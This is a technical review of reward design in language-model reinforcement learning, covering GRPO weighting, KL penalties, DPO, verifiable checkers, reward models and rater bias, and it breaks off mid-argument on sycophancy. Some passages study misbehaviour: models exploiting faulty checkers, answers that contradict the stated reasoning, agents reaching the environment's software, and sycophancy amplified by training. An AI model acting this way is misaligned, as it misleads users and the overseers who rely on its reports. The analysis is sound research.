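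| Chance of success p | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0 | 10.1 |

Rejection sampling gives a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time 50 times the weight of one it solves half the time, while GRPO gives it 5 times the weight. GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves, but rejection sampling does not. These figures assume many answers per prompt. With groups of eight answers, the weight by Davis and Recht's formulas is at most 8 for rejection sampling and about 2.65 for GRPO, because most groups for a very hard prompt contain no correct answer.

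A hard prompt can have a large weight and still produce a small update, because ∇p is usually small when p is small. In the one-parameter model above, ∇p = p(1 − p), so at p = 0.01 the update is about 0.01 under REINFORCE, 0.1 under GRPO and 0.99 under rejection sampling with unlimited samples. Like REINFORCE, GRPO learns fastest from prompts of medium difficulty in this model, but by a smaller margin.

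Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either of the other functions to p itself. On a single question, every increasing h ranks the possible policies in the same order. With many questions and a flexible enough model, all three functions have the same optimum, which is to answer every question correctly with certainty. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, neither of which is best on every task. They think its practical effects on a large set of questions are hard to guess.

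Their argument is convincing about the end point of training but covers little of what happens before it. Real training stops long before every success rate reaches 1, and prompts share parameters, so the weights on prompts can affect which abilities improve first and which get worse. The gains that Tajwar and colleagues reported from a logarithmic objective suggest that the choice of objective can matter. The mathematics gives no particular reason to prefer the arcsine, so the choice has to be settled by experiment.

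### Staying close to the starting model

Nothing in the algorithms so far preserves any part of the original model except its high-scoring answers. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call the result distribution collapse, since the best unrestricted policy gives only top-scoring answers, even if many others score nearly as well. A perfect reward function would not prevent this. In practice, a collapsed model writes repetitive and less fluent text.

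Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model as it was before reward training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)).

The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The new objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts. The developers choose β, which is a positive number.

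The best unrestricted policy for this objective has a simple formula. Define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R = β log(π* ÷ π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective for one prompt gives

Σ π (R − β log(π ÷ π_ref)) = β log Z − β Σ π log(π ÷ π*) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

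The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence from π* is zero, which means π = π*.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.25, the exponential factors are e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546, and dividing these by their total, 2.111, gives the optimal probabilities.

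| | Answer with reward 0 | Answer with reward 0.5 | Answer with reward 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| β = 1 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.094 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.416 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.968 |

At β = 0.25, the worst answer is still the most common, because the reference model gave it such a high probability. At β = 0.1, the best answer has a probability of about 94%. Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, so the trained model retains some of its variety.

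The same β restrains the model by different amounts in different algorithms. With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If GRPO's standardised advantages replace the rewards, Mroueh's analysis gives an exponent of 1 ÷ (β√(p(1 − p))), where p is the previous policy's success rate. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the exponent is at least twice as large and β restrains the model less. Mroueh also proves that the success rate can settle above the reference model's when this step is repeated.

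Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' theorem. In Bayesian inference, a prior distribution expresses how plausible each possibility was beforehand, and multiplying it by the strength of the evidence for each possibility gives the posterior. Here π_ref is the prior, exp(R ÷ β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior, which training tries to approximate. On this reading, developers decide separately which distribution of answers they want and how to obtain it. They could, for instance, sample from the original model and filter the results without changing any parameters. The correspondence is exact, though, unusually, developers set the strength of the "evidence" when they choose β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited help with such choices.

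The same formula leads to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solving it for the reward gives R = β log(π* ÷ π_ref) + β log Z, and the unknown Z cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. In the example with β = 0.25, the first term is β log(0.315 ÷ 0.09) ≈ 0.31 for the second answer and β log(0.259 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.81 for the third. These values differ by 0.5, as do the two rewards. In a standard model of human choice, the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. DPO therefore substitutes the model being trained for π* and adjusts it directly to make the choices people made more probable. It needs no new samples during training, but according to research that Clay and colleagues cite, methods that train on a fixed dataset in this way tend to concentrate probability on answers that were already likely.

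### What the starting model has to supply

An answer that the model never samples contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The KL formula also limits how much even a perfect optimiser can improve the model. With β = 0.25 and right-or-wrong rewards, the odds of success rise by a factor of 54.6. That raises a success rate of 1% to about 36%, but a rate of one in a million to only about one in 18,000. Researchers call the probability that the starting model gives to good answers its coverage, and several experiments in 2026 varied it.

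Clay and colleagues, whose film-quotation experiment showed the effect on a simple task, repeated the test on one problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise raised this to only 10.2%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the solution, it started at 26.6%, and training with the same reward raised this to 85.9%. When they instead trained the original model with partial credit for five intermediate results, awarded by a second language model, its success rate rose to 92.2%. Some of its solutions combined steps differently from the solution the researchers had used. A model they had trained to avoid the answer stayed at zero under either reward. The experiment shows that partial credit can overcome poor coverage, but it doesn't show how often developers could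 arrange such credit, because it used only one problem and a scoring scheme made for it.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asked whether knowing the parts of a task is enough. The two operations, performed on five-digit strings, were moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Qu taught small models each operation separately, to near-perfect accuracy, then used GRPO to train them on problems that combined two to four steps. Before GRPO, some models saw 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations. The table gives success rates on new problems before and after reward training for two of the three models.

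| Worked combinations seen first | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

The Gemma model in the first row apparently needed only a few successes on the training problems to start the process. It looks like a counterexample because it had solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but Qu checked the training problems afterwards and found that it had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts.

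Krishnamurthy and colleagues found much the same with their arithmetic puzzles. Reward training taught a model to solve chains of three to five puzzles if it had already seen chains of two, but a model that had seen only single puzzles made no progress. They note that this is in tension with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who reported that reward training could teach models to combine skills they had learned only separately. Qu's Gemma result suggests one way to reconcile the findings, which is that a model that combines its skills very rarely may seem unable to combine them at all.

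These experiments support a narrower claim than the common one that reward training adds nothing new. Training acts directly only on answers the model samples, but the same parameters produce its answers to every problem, so success on one problem can make the model more likely to solve others it has never solved. Each step samples from the updated model, so the model may later sample answers that it was very unlikely to produce at first. Training can also make the model far more reliable at applying a method it has already learned. One of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models had learned a suitable method for a harder type of puzzle but solved only 38.9% of these puzzles, and training raised this to 96.0%.

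Measurements on larger models are mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. Across their benchmarks and models, training most often raised the success rate on single attempts but reduced the number of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, Qwen's single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues from theory that ordinary reward training can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model's distribution already contains. The BoxNet result is compatible with this if the new successes came from solutions that were previously too rare to appear in 1,024 attempts, but then the difference between a new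 solution and a very rare one has little practical importance.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that the model used before and after training on 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model never uses a method, since a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them.

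When every answer to a problem fails, developers can help the model reach its first success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes using a stronger teacher model to guide a few examples near the limit of the student model's ability. Once a group of answers contains both successes and failures, developers can switch to ordinary reward training.

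### Gains from random scores

If the starting model contributes so much, an improvement after training may not be due to what the reward function measures. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The result is puzzling because a random score, like a baseline, is independent of the answer, so it should contribute zero to the average gradient.

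*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, sets out three competing explanations for the gains from random scores. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which breaks the symmetry behind the zero average. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 in one update, while a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random scores could then strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning by writing code. Chen and colleagues calculate that this bias is too small to explain the gains. They argue instead that random scores do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong answers for them to reward, and they also report gains in the Llama and QwQ families.

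The third explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that in Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random and inverted rewards, and found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of such contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement on another newer benchmark, but the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. It may only have learned to present its answers in the expected format.

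The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Clay and colleagues reproduced Qwen's gains using random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, accuracy barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and fell on another. For a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model, random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%, but general knowledge and instruction following barely declined. On 10,000 varied prompts, all three collapsed. The two prompt sets differed in size, repetition and variety, so the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the different results.

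Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers took saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development and trained each with correct and with random rewards. The last copy in the table comes from shortly after the start of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected, task-focused text.

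| Tokens of text seen | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 3,896 billion | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| A further 5 billion, in mid-training | Large | 26.8 points |

The eight runs behind the last average differed widely. Four of them reached between 59% and 77.5%, from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Across 12 copies from mid-training, the average change with random rewards also varied, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10.

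Mao and colleagues then trained the last two copies in the table on the same stored answers with the same random scores. When the earlier copy had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the later copy had written them, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later copy gained 13.7. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because both copies learned from the same accidentally rewarded mistakes. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run with random rewards. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

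The cause remains unsettled, but random rewards are a useful control. For the OLMo copy saved at the end of ordinary pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3, so nearly all the improvement depended on correct scores. For Qwen on MATH-500, random rewards produced almost three-quarters as much improvement as correct rewards, so the improvement alone would have been poor evidence that the reward function was good.

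## Rewards that check an answer automatically

A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by fixed rules, usually by checking the answer against a reference stored for that prompt, such as the correct result or a set of tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the suitable areas as mathematics, programming, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games that end in a win or a loss.

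Most verifiable rewards are outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result. A process reward also scores the steps, so in the earlier example it could give a low score to the model that guessed 80 from the usual speed of trains. But fixed rules can rarely check a step written in ordinary language, so process rewards mostly rely on a trained model.

### Matching a mathematical answer

Suppose a model is prompted to find the probability of drawing a red ball from a bag of three red and three blue ones, and to put its answer in a box. The stored answer is 1/2, and the model's response ends with 0.50 in a box. The program extracts the text inside the last box and normalises it by removing spaces, currency signs, trailing zeros and so on, which leaves 0.5. A crude program would then compare the strings "0.5" and "1/2" and return 0 because they differ, but a better one evaluates both as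 numbers and returns 1. If the answer is a formula such as (x + 1)², the program can use an algebra library to test whether its difference from the stored formula simplifies to zero.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a reward of this kind that returns 1 or 0. *Implment Reward Function for Dataset*, a documentation page for the training library verl, gives a simpler rule for GSM8K, in which the model must write its result after four hash signs and the reward function compares that string with the correct answer.

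Small differences between these programs affect which answers they accept. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Spaces and punctuation, typically a full stop or line break at the end, caused 93% of the errors in the default configuration of Math-Verify, a popular library. Another checker allowed a relative error of one in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. Models don't produce these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for real training. But two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on about half the rewrites, so two teams that report using the same library may be training on different rewards.

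### Running code

A programming problem is stored with a set of tests. The reward program extracts the code from the answer and runs it on each test input in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage the training system. It limits the time and memory the code can use, and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If the task is to find the median of a list, the expected output might be 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 in one test and 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 2, 3 in another. Code that sorts the list and returns a single middle element passes the first test and fails the second, so it scores 0 if the reward requires every test to pass. If all the tests used lists of odd length, this code would get full marks.

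The *Olmo 3* team tried both this all-or-nothing rule and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. For several of their datasets, a language model wrote both the solutions and the tests. The team ran the tests on the solutions, kept only the problems whose solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and removed the tests that failed. This removes tests that contradict the solution, but it can't detect a mistake that the solution and the tests share. Running the code also takes substantial engineering. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a single cluster of DeepSeek's platform manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

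### Instructions, proofs and agents

Programs can also check whether an answer obeys certain instructions, such as "use exactly three paragraphs" or "do not mention the word *price*". These checks don't test whether the answer makes sense. The IFEval benchmark defines 25 types of constraint that a fixed rule can test, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a training set of 56,339 prompts built from them. *Olmo 3* combines up to five constraints in one prompt and gives a reward of 1 only if the answer satisfies them all. A model that meets each of five constraints 80% of the time, independently, would earn that reward in about a third of its attempts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

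Formal proofs get the strictest checking. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so a proof with a false step can't earn a reward, and checking the outcome also checks the process. However, *Checking the Checkers* explains that the kernel only certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement correctly. It cites an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, some of which made problems trivial and others unprovable. Developers may also loosen the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification. The reward gave some credit to code that compiled but didn't verify, so a rising average reward did not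 necessarily mean more verified programs.

For agents, the program usually inspects the final state of a computer system. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which gave an NVIDIA model further training, shows how a reward can also cover damage along the way. Its tool-use reward is the share of required criteria met, minus a term for forbidden content. If the model makes a forbidden change to the system or causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes

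R = 0.25c − 0.25.

An agent that rebooks a flight perfectly but also cancels the hotel scores 0 instead of 1. An agent that meets half the criteria and cancels the hotel scores −0.125, which is worse than doing nothing. An agent that tries to reach the software behind the environment scores −0.25.

### Format, language and length

Extraction only works if the model puts its result where the program looks for it, so developers often add a small reward for format. In verl's GSM8K rule, a wrong result in the right format gets a reward of 0.1. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a weighted sum, 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format. GRPO can cancel the effect of the small format weight when it normalises the rewards. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong but four follow the format, the rewards are 0.1 and 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard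 deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for four right answers and four wrong ones.

Rewards can also discourage mixing languages, a similar problem of presentation. An early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a blunter rule for tasks without a checkable result, giving zero to any answer with inconsistent language.

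Length terms have larger side effects. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, give the usual form as

r = r_acc + λ r_len,

where r_acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_len falls as the answer gets longer, and λ sets the strength of the term. For example, let λ be 0.5 and r_len be minus the number of tokens divided by 10,000. A model gives three right answers, of 2,000, 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, and a wrong one of 2,000. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1, with a mean of 0.55. The long right answer is below the mean, so training makes it less likely. Hard problems often need long reasoning, and a fixed λ can therefore teach the model to stop too early on exactly those problems.

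Hu and colleagues address this by estimating the length at which the model is most often right, penalising only right answers longer than that, and choosing λ for each group so that no right answer falls below the mean. They report reasoning up to 52.6% shorter, with higher accuracy. As written, their formula sets λ to zero when every answer in the group is right, so it doesn't penalise length on the problems that are easiest for the model, where long reasoning is presumably most wasteful. One run in the Nemotron 3.5 study instead penalised long failures, subtracting up to 0.25 from answers that passed 32,768 tokens and scored no better than their group's mean. *DeepSeek-V4* uses different length penalties to train separate modes for quick and extended reasoning. The *Olmo 3* team tried a length reward and found no benefit on their benchmarks.

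### Rewards in published recipes

Tülu 3's checks covered only mathematics and exact instructions, and DeepSeek-R1's rule-based rewards for reasoning combined accuracy with format. *Olmo 3* covers more types of task. Its reasoning model has 104,869 prompts: 30,186 in mathematics, 30,186 with instruction constraints, 23,110 in programming and 21,387 in general chat. For the chat prompts, about a fifth of the total, a language model rather than a fixed rule scores each answer from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

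The 2026 reports keep this division between checkable tasks and others. *Step 3.5 Flash* pairs each checkable prompt with its own checking program and uses a separate comparison model for other tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* uses simple rules or test cases where it can, and a language model with written criteria elsewhere. It uses these rewards only to train specialist models, one for each area, and then trains the final model to imitate more than ten of them, so the checks affect the final model only indirectly.

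### How often the check is wrong

Verifiable rewards don't use a learned reward model, so they avoid reward-model error, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls their main advantage. The check can still pass a wrong solution or reject a right one, and for mathematics the second error is more common. The guide mistakenly says that passing a wrong solution is the only way these rewards can fail.

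Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based mathematics checkers on real answers, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they rejected an average of 14% of right answers, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match. The rejection rate was above 40% on general science questions. For example, rules may fail to match answers in different units, such as "180 minutes" and "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrongful rejections to ordinary words in the model's answer or the stored one.

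Tests tend to accept wrong code because they try only a few inputs, whereas comparison with a reference answer tends to reject right answers written in a different form. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally that failing a check is evidence of an error, but passing shows only that the checker found none of the errors it looks for. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. Another study found that 61.9% of tests that language models had written for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference repair, so the direction of the error also depends on who writes the tests.

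If errors occur at random, their average effect is easy to calculate. Let FN be the share of right answers rejected and FP the share of wrong answers accepted. Right answers then score 1 − FN on average and wrong ones FP, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − FP − FN.

The table shows a model that answers a problem correctly 25% of the time. The advantages are average scores minus the overall mean.

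| Checker | Mean reward | Advantage of right answers | Advantage of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Rejects 14% of right answers | 0.215 | +0.645 | −0.215 |
| Accepts 14% of wrong answers | 0.355 | +0.645 | −0.215 |
| Rejects half the right answers and accepts half the wrong ones | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two 14% errors have the same average effect, because J is 0.86 in both cases, but they differ in how noisy they make the signal, especially on hard problems. If the model is right only 1% of the time, a checker that rejects 14% of right answers still rewards only right ones. With a checker that accepts 14% of wrong answers, about 93% of the rewarded answers are wrong, so finding the useful signal takes many more samples. A programming experiment in *Checking the Checkers* fits this. With J at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false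 rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

Some models can apparently tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment in the same review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. The Qwen result is weaker evidence because even random rewards have raised a Qwen model's score on this benchmark. Real errors are also seldom random. If a checker always rejects a final full stop, the model harmlessly learns to leave it out, but the model can exploit a checker that always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer.

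Huang and colleagues reduced the false rejections by using a small language model to recheck only the answers the rules had rejected. Average accuracy after training rose from 55.0% to 57.3% across six benchmarks, and training took about a quarter longer. More accurate checkers don't always help this much. *Checking the Checkers* describes one that was far better than Math-Verify at classifying answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

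### Right answers from bad reasoning

An outcome reward can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one. Even so, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it favours sound reasoning on average. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the chance after flawed reasoning, and p the share of answers with sound reasoning. The mean reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting it from α and β gives average advantages of

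(1 − p)(α − β) for sound reasoning and −p(α − β) for flawed reasoning.

GRPO also divides both advantages by the standard deviation, which doesn't change their signs. As long as α is larger than β, training makes sound reasoning more common. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the advantages before this division are +0.48 for sound reasoning and −0.12 for flawed reasoning. But 57% of the right answers in this example come from flawed reasoning, and each of them gets the full reward.

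The proof is correct but covers less than the paper's title suggests. It treats all flawed reasoning as one category, so training could still make a shortcut more likely if that shortcut succeeds more often than sound reasoning. Such shortcuts are plausible on multiple-choice questions, for example. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail, and that training may then reinforce a bias the model already has. They also point out that the argument applies to any feature that correlates with right answers, including length, which may partly explain why reasoning tends to get longer during training.

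One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards, using a smaller language model to judge each chain of reasoning several times. When only the final answer had to be right, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, a pattern that others had taken as a sign that reward training narrows what a model can do. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. In the researchers' own training run, the proportion of right answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its answers still contained flawed reasoning.

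Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) found a less favourable result in *Prioritizing the Best* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images. Training on outcome rewards raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 49.0% to 53.6%. When they counted only correct answers that agreed with the model's reasoning, accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. In one case, the model concluded in its reasoning that X was −11 but then gave the correct answer, 10. The model may have been getting better at finding answers without using its written reasoning, which in Wen and colleagues' terms raises β and narrows the gap that the theorem depends on.

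The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because one measured soundness in a large text model on competition mathematics and the other measured consistency in a small vision model. Both used language models as judges. Outcome rewards can improve reasoning, but a rise in accuracy doesn't show that reasoning has improved.

### Scoring the steps

A process reward model is a network trained to score each step of an answer. In principle, it can penalise a lucky guess and identify which step went wrong. Jia and colleagues compared a process reward model with two other ways of judging the reasoning, adding each to the outcome reward.

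| Reward | Accuracy | Accuracy with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| With a process reward model | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| With a judge that scores each answer separately | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| With a judge that ranks the right answers | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The process reward model helped early in training, then became less useful as the policy's answers changed. The ranking method worked best. It compares only the answers that passed the outcome check and adjusts their rewards by amounts that add up to zero. With three right answers and no ties, the adjustments are +0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the rewards are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The worst right answer still scores more than a wrong one, which gets 0.

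*Checking the Checkers* reports that when a process reward model was used as the main reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. In another experiment, 43% of the apparent gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers, which suggests that the reward model had been scoring style as well as logic. The human labels used to train such models are also unreliable. Errors affect about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection of marked solutions. One method that avoided the collapse in accuracy used the process reward model only when every answer in a group had failed the outcome check, a case in which the outcome reward alone gives no signal.

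## Rewards learned from human comparisons

No fixed rule can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or an explanation is clear. To score answers like these, developers collect human judgements and train a network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

Developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, rather than to score each one. One person's 6 out of ten may be another's 8, but both may still prefer the same answer. Hasanaliyev and colleagues note that listing the relevant qualities in advance and scoring each one would be onerous, especially for something as hard to define as helpfulness. In a comparison, the rater decides how to weigh accuracy against tone or length. But a comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is, or whether both answers are bad.

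### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects choices to scores. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z).

The function σ is called the logistic function. If two answers have the same score, each wins half the time. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4.

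Lambert describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. For each comparison, they then adjust the parameters to reduce the loss

−log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r)),

where y_c is the answer the rater chose and y_r the one the rater rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Widening the gap slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly have the most influence on it. If 73 out of 100 people choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when the gap is log(73 ÷ 27), or about 1. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Developers usually go through the comparisons only once, to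 avoid fitting accidents of the particular examples.

The gap therefore reflects how predictable people's choices are, which can differ from how much the choice matters. If 98% of raters choose A because it is slightly clearer than B, the gap is about 4. If B contains a dangerous mistake but only 73% of raters choose A, the gap is about 1.

The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a history question 3 and 2, and two poems written for another prompt 0 and −1. Subtracting 10 from both history scores gives −7 and −8, and the predicted choices stay the same. The original scores of 3 and 0 therefore don't show that the better history answer is better than the better poem. The undetermined constant does no harm in GRPO, but it could mislead developers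 who use the scores to find the prompts that a model handles worst, or who set one minimum score for all prompts.

The earlier results on predicting expected reward suggest that reward models in use score answers to different prompts on a shared scale, at least to some extent. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that there are two possible reasons. The training data typically contain many prompts with only a few answers each, which may push the network towards a single scale. Some kinds of answer, such as refusals, may also score badly whatever the prompt.

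### Do raters agree?

The argument for using the fitted score as a measure of what people want is that people choose the better answer more often than not, their mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, and the reward model learns the pattern that remains. This works only if raters share a standard, notice errors, and judge an answer by its consequences.

Random disagreement does little harm. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitted scores rank answers by their average benefit if deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild technical condition holds. Errors from careless clicking can meet these conditions, in which case more data will average them out.

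A bias that raters share does not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, and the usual quality check of whether raters agree with each other won't remove that bias. Ratings can also match each other better than they match the truth. In a programming study described below, different people's ratings of the same programs had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the programs worked.

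One such bias is towards longer answers. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that learned rewards correlated strongly with length, and that training on them with PPO consistently produced longer answers. A longer answer may be better because it contains more information. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, length explained only part of the trained models' advantage.

Flattery is harder to defend. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing comparisons which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Researchers call a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes, even when it is false, sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how reward training affects it. Their result for the KL-penalised objective can be put in terms of odds. For a prompt that contains a false belief,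 ideal training multiplies the odds of agreeing with the user by

(average of exp(R ÷ β) over agreeing answers) ÷ (average of exp(R ÷ β) over correcting answers),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and both averages use the starting model's answers. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and agreeing answers always score 0.5 more than corrections. With β = 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and the model now agrees 76% of the time.

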